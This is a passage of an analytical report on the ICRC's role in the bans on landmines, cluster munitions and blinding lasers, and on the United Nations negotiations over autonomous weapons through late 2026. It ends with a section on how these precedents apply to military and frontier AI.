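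Others argue that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Kellenberger himself acknowledged in 2011 that a robot might behave more cautiously than a soldier, because it has no fear for its own life and could wait for better information before firing. The ICRC objected in 2021 that humans use both autonomous and other weapons, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who leave the choice to a target profile. It added that autonomous weapons reduce precision, because their users know less about what the weapons will hit.

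The dispute arises partly because "precise" has two meanings. An autonomous weapon may hit the object it has identified more reliably than a soldier would, but be more likely to identify the wrong object. Which effect is larger depends on the weapon and the place, and the ICRC has published no trials that measure it. Its claim that autonomy always makes the task harder follows more from its definition than from data. The ICRC argues more convincingly that a ban on attacking people autonomously would not deprive armies of more accurate guidance and better sensors, because they can have both while humans still choose the targets.

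In June 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* made the broader claim that today's most technologically sophisticated wars had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against manufacturers' promises, but it is poor evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, since soldiers chose most of the targets in those wars.

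Military need is a more serious obstacle to banning autonomous weapons than it was to banning blinding lasers. The ICRC's 2021 paper lists what armies hope to gain: faster targeting, control of ground without soldiers, attacks that continue when the enemy jams communications, and large swarms that need few operators. It does not dispute these advantages. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) adds that people cannot react quickly enough to defend vehicles against anti-tank rockets, so some defences have to fire by themselves. The ICRC's scheme allows such defences because they target objects rather than people. The ICRC has also partly accommodated weapons that must operate despite jamming. In 2021 it asked for effective human supervision of all permitted weapons, but by 2025 it wanted supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where that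 was impossible, a device to destroy or neutralise the weapon.

States have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. Sassóli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, cited a definition that required a weapon to learn or adapt as circumstances change, which would exclude mines and most ships' guns. In 2021 France proposed to separate "fully" from "partially" autonomous lethal weapons and prohibit only the first group. The disarmament monitors at Reaching Critical Will objected in their *CCW Report* that France and its allies defined that group as weapons that operate without any human interaction, or are even built by other machines. Armies would give up nothing under such a ban. The ICRC's definition, by contrast, is so broad that it includes weapons almost everybody accepts. Its two-part structure makes this manageable, because a weapon can meet the definition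 and still be lawful under conditions.

Some critics think a ban would miss the real danger. The World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018) pointed out that a machine gun triggered by a heat sensor would be a misuse of quite simple automation, and that operators of less autonomous systems can also lose effective control if they have too much information and too little time. The ICRC's proposal would make the gun illegal, since its definition ignores sophistication. But it does not cover a system whose operator approves a computer's suggestions every few seconds and so chooses the targets only formally. The ICRC addresses such decision aids separately.

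### Two appeals with the United Nations

In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. As UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported, they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a line that states must not cross. Guterres gave the appeal the authority of the UN's highest office. The joint appeal also posed little risk to the ICRC's neutrality, since the two leaders accused no army and asked the same of all governments.

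The two leaders repeated the appeal on 25 August 2026 in a text published by the ICRC. They wrote that their basic concerns had not changed but that the gap between the technology and the rules had widened. This time they asked for negotiations to begin, which shows how far states had fallen behind the first appeal. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they also noted that arms manufacturers had sought greater clarity about the law and that engineers had raised concerns about the systems they were building. The builders of the technology partly stood in for victims, as doctors and blinded veterans had in the laser campaign, although manufacturers who want clear rules do not necessarily want strict ones.

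By then a CCW expert group had a draft that followed the two-part approach. Three days after the appeal, the ICRC (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations in 2027, but asked governments to add the ban on weapons that target people and the limit to military objectives by nature. Both would give commanders a fixed rule instead of a standard to interpret, and the first is the centre of the ICRC's ethical case. The ICRC did not make its support for negotiations conditional on either. On 3 December, after the CCW's review conference in November, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which urged states to return to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

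## Allies and negotiating forums

By the autumn of 2026 the ICRC had endorsed a draft set of rules on autonomous weapons, but only governments could decide to negotiate a treaty. For mines and cluster munitions, coalitions of campaign groups had pushed governments to negotiate, and a few friendly states had then called a conference. Those states also had to choose a forum, which mattered because a forum's rules determine whether one government can block all the others.

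### The ICRC, the campaigns and the core groups

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines grew from six organisations in 1992 to more than a thousand five years later. Its members lobbied in their own capitals, kept a public list of the governments that favoured a ban, and criticised the others by name. At the CCW review of 1995–96, governments shut these campaigners out of the negotiating sessions but let the ICRC stay as an observer and comment on the drafts.

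A core group is the handful of governments that pay for the meetings, write the first draft of the treaty and chair the negotiations. Canada and Austria did most of this for mines, and Norway did it for cluster munitions. The ICRC gave these governments legal advice and medical evidence, and it hosted meetings that their opponents were also willing to attend.

The roles of the ICRC and campaign groups overlapped. The ICRC ran its own advertising campaign against mines, and a campaign group, Norwegian People's Aid, produced some of the best technical evidence on cluster munitions. In 2007 it published a study of the M85 bomblet with Colin King and Ove Dullum, two of the specialists who spoke at Montreux.

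The ICRC never joined the coalitions against mines, cluster munitions or autonomous weapons. Membership would have tied it to their demands, which were often broader than its own, and to their public attacks on particular governments, whose soldiers control access to prisoners and the wounded. It would also have made the ICRC less useful to the campaigners. Military engineers came to Geneva in 1994 to defend mines, and officers came to Montreux in 2007 to defend cluster munitions, because the ICRC, which hosted the meetings, was not part of the campaigns. But staying outside meant that the ICRC sometimes asked for less than the treaty eventually contained, as it did on cluster munitions.

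### Mines: from the CCW to Ottawa

The CCW review conference met in three sessions between September 1995 and May 1996. The forty or so governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines could not outvote the rest, so the conference amended the existing protocol on mines. The new version applied to civil wars, outlawed anti-personnel mines that a metal detector cannot find, and required self-destruct devices on those scattered from aircraft or artillery. Governments could delay the last two requirements for nine years, and armies could still use mines.

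During the conference, campaigners had brought together a few governments that favoured a ban, and Canada offered to host a larger meeting. Fifty governments took part in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and another 24 observed. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, invited them all to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty still to be negotiated. The announcement surprised and annoyed some of Canada's allies. The United States, and at first Britain and France, preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that also works by consensus. That body never managed to begin talks on mines.

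Austria wrote the draft treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In June 1997, 97 governments meeting in Brussels endorsed a declaration in favour of a total ban, and governments had to endorse it to take a full part in the final negotiations in Oslo that September. Full participants therefore accepted the ban before negotiating its terms, which reversed the usual order of diplomacy. The Oslo rules also allowed a two-thirds majority to adopt a text, and the organisers let campaigners attend and speak.

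The United States joined the Oslo talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep the anti-personnel mines in its mixed anti-tank systems, a delay before the main duties took effect, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other governments insisted on a ban without exceptions. President Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

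The ICRC's lawyers commented on drafts of the new treaty. The CCW protocol had defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near it or touches it. The ICRC objected that a manufacturer could claim a mine had a different primary purpose, and the new treaty left out "primarily". The ICRC's delegate had made a similar argument about the word "specifically" in the laser protocol. The treaty's preamble cites the call for a total ban as evidence of the public conscience, and credits both the Red Cross Movement and the campaign.

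### Cluster munitions: two tracks at once

In November 2006, the ICRC asked CCW states for a new agreement on cluster munitions, but the conference agreed only to continue expert discussions. Norway immediately announced that it would hold its own meeting. Forty-nine governments came to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians".

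Because the phrase did not specify which types caused such harm, it attracted governments such as Britain that hoped to keep some of their own. A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru then led the talks through meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Britain gave up its last two types during the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. In return for the support of American allies, the treaty allows members to take part in joint military operations with states that still use the weapon. Ninety-four states signed it in December.

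The United States, Russia and China preferred the CCW. In November 2007, with the Oslo process well under way, CCW members told their experts to negotiate a proposal that balanced military and humanitarian considerations. They had refused such a mandate a year earlier, and competition from Oslo probably changed their position.

The CCW talks continued until November 2011. The final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed armies to keep many newer ones, some of them for a transition period of up to twelve years. The ICRC opposed it, arguing that states had never before adopted a humanitarian treaty weaker than one already in force. About fifty governments also objected, and the draft failed under the consensus rule, which this time helped the supporters of a strong ban.

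| | CCW | Stand-alone process |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Major military powers and their critics | States that accept the aim in advance |
| How they decide | Consensus | Two-thirds vote if consensus fails |
| Result on mines | 1996: restrictions | 1997: total ban |
| Result on cluster munitions | 2011: no agreement | 2008: ban on nearly all types |
| Who stayed outside | Few major military powers | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, among others |

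The best argument for the CCW is that all five countries in the table's last row accepted its amended mine protocol, which gives them some legal duties on mines that the Ottawa treaty could not impose on them. Blinding lasers are the best case for it, because the American military had little use for them and the United States accepted the ban. When major powers want the weapon, treaty supporters have to choose between a weak text that includes those powers and a strong one that does not.

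### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members first put autonomous weapons on their agenda in November 2013, seven months after the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. They held three informal meetings and then set up a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017. They endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but could not agree at their 2021 review conference to negotiate a treaty.

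Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its group of governmental experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair revised a single draft from one session to the next. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report the experts adopted in September 2026 left out some of their progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

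Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. A second resolution in 2024 led to two days of consultations in New York. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the Assembly voted on a call for CCW members to begin negotiations. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, reports that only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

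Campaigners quote several counts of supporting states, which measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* uses the strictest definition of support among the large counts, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes those 98 states more loosely, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

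| What governments supported | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' draft as a basis for negotiations | 42 | September 2025 |
| The same | Over 70 | September 2026 |
| CCW negotiations on "an instrument" | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | October 2026 |
| A binding instrument, or openness to one | 98 | November 2026 |
| Negotiations completed within one year | About 12 | November 2026 |

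The largest number is the least informative, because an "instrument" can be voluntary rather than binding. EU diplomats said Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the governments resisting binding rules, but none of the four voted against the October resolution.

The same problem affects opinion polls. A survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, found that 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. Nearly every government in Geneva also wanted some kind of control, so this result does not show how many respondents would support a ban.

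### The review conference of November 2026

Seven states from several regions proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons during 2027. Four of them (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. The other three were Belgium, Brazil and Panama. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that they wanted 25 days of negotiations, starting from the elements experts had agreed on in September. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028.

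The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November without an agenda. Russia insisted that observer organisations speak only at the end of the day, and only in a "non-politicised manner". Løvold (2026) explained in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. But the condition covered every observer organisation, including the ICRC.

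Delegates moved the talks into informal sessions to get around the obstruction, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. A clear majority backed the Peruvian timetable early in the week. The text then shrank in stages, which Løvold (2026) describes in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
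| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
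| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. The experts now have until 2028 to draft a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it legally binding.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), had proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. Washington got a shorter process than it wanted, but the experts may still produce the kind of text it asked for.

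Supporters of a treaty replied that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The 98 on their side were not fully united. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

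The ICRC had asked governments to draft binding rules within a year. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that better technology could not fix the ethical problem of an algorithm making life-and-death decisions. After the vote, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Jurist reported that the ICRC had renewed its call for binding rules to preserve "meaningful human control". Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty and later founded Lex International, was blunter, telling the Associated Press that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

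Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. It is progress, though small. The 2023 mandate called for the experts to produce elements of an instrument, and the new one calls for the instrument itself. But the experts must again agree by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each refuse a binding text in 2028 as easily as they did in 2026. *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wants new law as saying the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

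### Whether to copy the mine campaign

Canada and Norway each responded to a failure in the CCW by starting a separate process, and many campaigners want a government to do the same for autonomous weapons. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the German researchers Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against mines and blinding lasers. They argued that it was unlikely to succeed because it was following the pattern of those earlier campaigns too closely.

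Negotiators can define a mine and soldiers can recognise one, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, so a proposal to ban a class of machines leads to long arguments about which machines belong to it. Amputees spoke for the campaign against mines, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had no victims and relied heavily on images that recalled science fiction. Armies also expected far more from autonomy than from landmines or blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer recommended that the campaign rethink its choice of forum, its message and the kind of rule it wanted. They favoured a duty to keep weapons under human control over a ban on a type of weapon. They also preferred an appeal to human dignity to the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which might one day become false as software improves.

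In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch took a different view of the precedents. It accepted that autonomous weapons raise new problems, but it used earlier treaties as models for individual provisions. One treaty might be the model for a general duty, and another for a specific ban or a requirement to act. The campaign had moved in the same direction in late 2019, when it published an outline for a treaty that combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control with prohibitions on particular weapons. The two sides were therefore closer on what a treaty should contain than the title of Rosert and Sauer's article suggests.

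The military value of autonomous weapons is harder for campaigners to answer because it is an obstacle in every forum. A government that wants the weapons can block a treaty inside the CCW and stay away from negotiations held elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) nevertheless recommended moving negotiations out of the CCW, either to an independent process like those on mines and cluster munitions or to the General Assembly, which had set up the negotiations on the nuclear ban. It argued that a few states should not be able to decide for everyone else how strong the law will be.

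Before the November conference opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, told a radio interviewer that she did not expect Russia or the United States to accept legal limits in the CCW, Løvold reported. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the mine and cluster munition treaties. A National Society can press its own government in this way, while the ICRC, which has to deal with all governments, keeps to calling for binding rules.

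A General Assembly process would need only a majority, but the 163 votes in October do not show that a majority supports leaving the CCW, since the resolution asked the CCW itself to negotiate. An independent process would need a host and a core group, and the seven states behind the October proposal are the obvious candidates. It would also have to attract undecided governments that make advanced weapons. Britain gave up its last cluster munitions in the final days at Dublin because it did not want to be left out of the treaty. France and Germany would face a similar choice over autonomous weapons, but Russia's huge use of drones in Ukraine gives them much more reason to refuse than Britain had in 2008.

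## How well the bans have held

A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to start without Russia and the United States, as the treaties on mines and cluster munitions did. The record of those two treaties is the best evidence of what such an agreement can achieve.

### Counting mine casualties

The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other explosives left over from war. That was 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), published by the mine clearance charity MAG. About 84 percent of the victims were civilians.

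In a statement by its president, the ICRC (2025) put casualties before the ban at about 24,000 a year and wrote that the treaty's results had cut them by over 75 percent from their peak in the late 1990s. But the 24,000 figure is based on an old estimate of 2,000 a month, while the campaign counts only recorded cases. The ICRC's register for 1996 held 7,404 casualties, not many more than the campaign recorded for 2025. Because that register missed many victims, the true fall must be larger than these records show, but nobody can say by how much.

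The campaign's own yearly casualty count has not declined steadily either. It fell below 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere. The campaign recorded 165,724 casualties between 1999, when the treaty took effect, and the end of 2024, according to Common Dreams. That averages about 6,400 a year, fewer than in 2025.

The yearly total depends heavily on which wars are being fought and where refugees are going home. Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which have never joined the treaty. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that in Myanmar both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines, while Syria's casualties rose by more than 50 percent as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government. Syria's increase accounts for about four-fifths of the worldwide increase.

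Improvised mines, made outside factories, add to the problem. MAG reports that fighters are using more of them in places already densely contaminated. The treaty's definition covers improvised mines that victims set off, but the armed groups that build them have not signed the treaty. Such groups used anti-personnel mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, according to Handicap International's *Major Findings Landminen Monitor 2025* (2025). The engineers who met in Geneva in 1994 expected fighters who had to improvise to lay fewer mines. They may have been right. Nobody knows how many mines these groups would have laid if factory-made ones were still easy to buy.

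Clearance saves lives too, and some of the money for it came from outside the treaty. UN News (2025) quoted Ruth Bottomley, the Monitor's funding specialist, as saying that mine clearance relied heavily on a few donors, above all the United States, which froze its funding in 2025. The area of land cleared or released as safe fell that year. Still, the treaty probably helped attract this money, because it gave donors a common goal and mined countries a deadline.

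Year-to-year changes are also less certain than they look. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) lists 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025, as of June 2026. By November, the campaign's researchers had found 1,891. The difference is larger than the worldwide increase in casualties between 2024 and 2025.

### Stockpiles, producers and users

The treaty's effect is easier to see in what governments did with their mines.

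| | Before the treaty | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | No general duty to destroy them | Over 55 million mines destroyed by 94 countries |
| Producers | More than 50 countries at one time or another | 12 countries on the campaign's 2025 list, none of them members |
| States and territories with mined land | 99 in 1999 | 57 in 2024 |
| States using mines | Common in most wars | Myanmar and Russia on a large scale, a few others on a smaller one |

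The figures for stockpiles and mined land come from Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which also reports that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Croatia finished in March 2026.

Governments had no obvious reason to destroy so many usable mines without a treaty that required them to do so within four years. Some would have scrapped old stock anyway, but dozens of armies destroyed their mines on a similar schedule, including some that had defended the weapon in the 1990s. The treaty is the simplest explanation. The table's figures for producers should be read with more caution, because the campaign lists any country that has not renounced production, even if its factories are idle.

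The evidence that the ban restrains states outside the treaty is mixed. Global Rift argues that for years even the major powers that had refused to join largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. Stigma may explain some of that restraint, though those powers also fought few wars in which they had to hold a long front line. Russia laid mines in huge numbers when it had to hold one. ReliefWeb's *More Landmine Casualties Reported as Countries Convene for Ban Treaty Meeting* (2024) describes Russia's conduct in Ukraine as the first case of a state outside the treaty using anti-personnel mines on a member's territory.

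### The countries that left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia and gave its invasion of Ukraine as their reason. In a statement carried by Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*, Finland's government said it was still committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims but had reassessed its "defence needs in the deteriorated security environment".

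Some of the countries leaving the landmine ban plan to acquire mines, not merely keep the option open. Finland plans to acquire a million, according to Overton's *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* (2026). Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland intend to manufacture millions. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country wanted to be able to mine its border within 48 hours of a threat.

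Their case resembles the American one for Korea, since they have a known border and professional armies. The comparison is weaker if the border is mined in two days, because soldiers in a hurry may not mark and record the mines they lay. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so geography alone does not explain why the others left.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. So in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful under the treaty, and Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also hold that members cannot suspend it. The campaign has found growing signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines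 in 2024 and 2025, but has not established the scale. The United States has supplied Ukraine with some of these mines.

Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that mass Russian use of mines gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The complaint is serious, but the treaty's ban was written to cover this situation. Members may "never under any circumstances" use the weapon, so that one army's mines would not excuse another's. Mines and unexploded munitions may already contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine, and any mines its own army lays will add to the land that Ukrainians must eventually clear.

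In June 2025, the ICRC's president warned the departing governments that their decisions put lives at risk and could undo decades of progress. She rejected the suggestion that modern mines are safer because they switch themselves off, saying that such mines existed before 1997, that negotiators had deliberately included them in the ban, and that they often fail to self-destruct. The ICRC release *These weapons belong in the past* (2026) again warned against retreating from the treaty.

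The June statement did not answer the governments' main argument, which was military. The ICRC had commissioned its 1996 study to answer that kind of argument, but this time it argued only on humanitarian grounds. None of the five governments changed its mind. By December 2026 the treaty had 162 members, as Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands had joined while the five left. The new members partly offset the departures in number, but Russia is unlikely to invade any of them.

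### Cluster munitions

No member of the cluster munitions treaty has used the weapon since states adopted the treaty, and by 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In 2025, clearance teams cleared more contaminated land than in any earlier year, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026).

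Yet 2025 was the second-worst year for casualties since the campaign began counting. Mines Action Canada (2026) gives the total as at least 1,063, nearly three and a half times the figure for 2024. Attacks caused 946, and duds left from earlier strikes caused 117. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty, and both have used the weapon, so full compliance by the treaty's members would not have prevented most of these casualties.

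The ICRC's case in 2006 relied heavily on duds, but during a war, strikes on inhabited places do most of the recorded harm. Duds go on injuring people for decades, so their share of the harm will grow after the fighting stops, as it did in Laos.

Countries outside the treaty also continue to make and trade cluster munitions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) lists 17 countries that make them or have not ruled out doing so, none of which is a member. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and North Korean cluster munitions were found in Ukraine in 2025. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make the weapons for the United States, although it had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer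 had stopped. According to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026), the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more.

These deals suggest that the treaty has not created the worldwide stigma against cluster munitions that its supporters hoped for. Some governments outside it may have found the deals embarrassing, but not enough to stop. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the treaty changed its members' behaviour, and even that is open to doubt, since many of them had little use for the weapon. Britain and Germany are better examples of such a change than most members, because both had wanted to keep some of their stocks.

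In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, as Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) records. Its government argued that Russia's invasion had changed the region's security and that it was too dangerous to renounce a weapon Russia was using freely. No other member had followed by September 2025, when Vanuatu's accession brought membership back to 112. The mine treaty has suffered much larger losses, but Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia had never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so few countries on Russia's border were members that could leave.

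### Blinding lasers and dazzlers

No army is publicly known to have fielded a laser designed to blind the naked eye since the protocol came into force in 1998. The protocol has no inspections, so an army could have a few in storage. Using them widely would be hard to hide, because doctors would see soldiers with burned retinas and no other wound.

Armies have, however, bought dazzlers, lasers meant to briefly overwhelm a person's sight. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq to warn drivers who did not stop. The protocol permits dazzlers because they are not designed to blind permanently, but it still requires armies to take precautions when using them. A beam that only dazzles a distant driver may burn the eye at close range.

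The ICRC has never been comfortable with the line between blinding and dazzling lasers. In its *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021), it put "temporarily" in quotation marks when describing what dazzlers do. It noted that armies had made significant changes in laser weapons since 1998, and that doctors had revised their understanding of blindness, on which the protocol's definition depends. It accused no government of breaking the ban, but asked states to share their policies on precautions and to consider giving the subject its own agenda item in 2022. It also holds that the ban has become customary law and so binds states that never accepted the protocol.

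### Do early bans work best?

In its 2025 paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argued that the most successful bans were the ones states adopted before anyone had developed or used the weapon. This is plausible, because before a weapon enters service, no army has trained with it, no factory depends on it and there are no stocks to destroy. The ban on blinding laser weapons is the obvious example.

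One objection to early bans is that states accept them only for technologies they do not much want. Two older cases support this. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles, which no army had yet used, collapsed in the First World War. The same conference adopted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When the balloon ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia declined to sign, and all three bombed from the air a few years later.

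| Ban | Use before the ban | How much armies wanted the weapon | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | None | Badly, once the war had stalled | Both sides broke it |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Almost none | More each year as aircraft improved | Major powers let it go |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Very little | No known violation |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Very wide | Little for most members, much near Russia after 2022 | Most members complied, five left |
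| Cluster munitions, 2008 | At least 24 countries and territories | Little for most members, much for Russia and the United States | Members complied, outsiders carried on |

Timing predicts these outcomes poorly, since two of the three early bans failed. How much armies wanted the weapon predicts them rather well. But if one judges the demand in the third column by whether armies gave the weapon up, the objection can never be proved wrong. For lasers, there is at least independent evidence, because officers and officials doubted the weapon's usefulness before states adopted the ban.

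The ICRC's claim also leaves out proposed early bans that governments never agreed to. Campaigners have sought a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, for example, without securing a treaty. A list of adopted bans omits such attempts, so it makes acting early look safer than it is.

The two explanations overlap, because armies often come to want a weapon by using it. An early ban might prevent that, in which case the low demand for blinding lasers today is partly a result of the ban. Testing this would require evidence of how much armies valued weapons before anyone proposed banning them, from budgets, war plans or officers' testimony, and a comparison of weapons that armies valued about equally but that states banned at different stages. With so few bans, the comparison would be rough. A better test would come if a weapon that states had banned early later became cheap and useful. If blinding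 lasers became an obvious way to win battles and armies still went without them, the ICRC's claim would be much stronger.

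## Applying the precedents to frontier AI

Governments gave up blinding lasers because they expected little from them, but they and the companies building frontier AI expect a great deal from it. Humanitarian bodies have so far asked mainly for limits on what armies do with AI, while the UN has also asked for oversight of AI companies. Demands to halt the most ambitious work have come mostly from scientists and campaigners.

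### What the ICRC has asked for

In September 2025 Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, spoke at a UN Security Council debate on AI. Her speech, which the ICRC published as *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, covered autonomous weapons, decision support systems and cyber tools. Decision support systems combine data from many sources and recommend whom to attack or detain. Droege warned that commanders may simply approve the recommendations, because the systems work so fast and people tend to trust computers too readily. Cyber tools that find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computers could damage civilian infrastructure and escalate a conflict.

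Droege asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to preserve human control and judgement in every decision that puts the life or dignity of people in war at risk. The second request covers decision support systems, but she did not ask states to ban them or adopt binding rules on them. She proposed structured discussions in the Security Council and the General Assembly. The ICRC took a similar position on autonomous weapons between 2015 and 2021, when it wanted limits but had not settled on their legal form.

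Droege based the ICRC's authority on 160 years of battlefield experience, in which its delegates had seen the results of every new weapon. This is true of mines but not of blinding lasers, which states banned before the ICRC could see what they would do in a war. Droege also cited those lasers, recalling that their promoters had called them less lethal than bullets. Her warning about such claims is sensible, but the laser ban shows that the ICRC can also make a good case without battlefield experience.

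On 24 November 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued in a speech to the Council that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever weapons, technologies or methods armies use. That principle covers a general-purpose AI model used in a military headquarters, but not the same model used in a laboratory or a bank. The ICRC appears to have no position on frontier AI as such. Its requests concern how armies use AI, whatever the size of the model.

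Droege did not ask for anything on nuclear command either, although she quoted the American general Omar Bradley, who in 1948 described a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". The ICRC wants states to prohibit nuclear weapons, and it may be wary of a rule about who can launch them because such a rule could seem to accept that someone is allowed to.

### The United Nations and the campaigns

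The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has been more direct about nuclear weapons. In September 2025 he insisted that decisions on their use "must rest with humans – not machines", as UN News reported. He repeated the demand to the Security Council on 24 November 2026 and, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), called the integration of AI with nuclear command systems a recipe for catastrophe.

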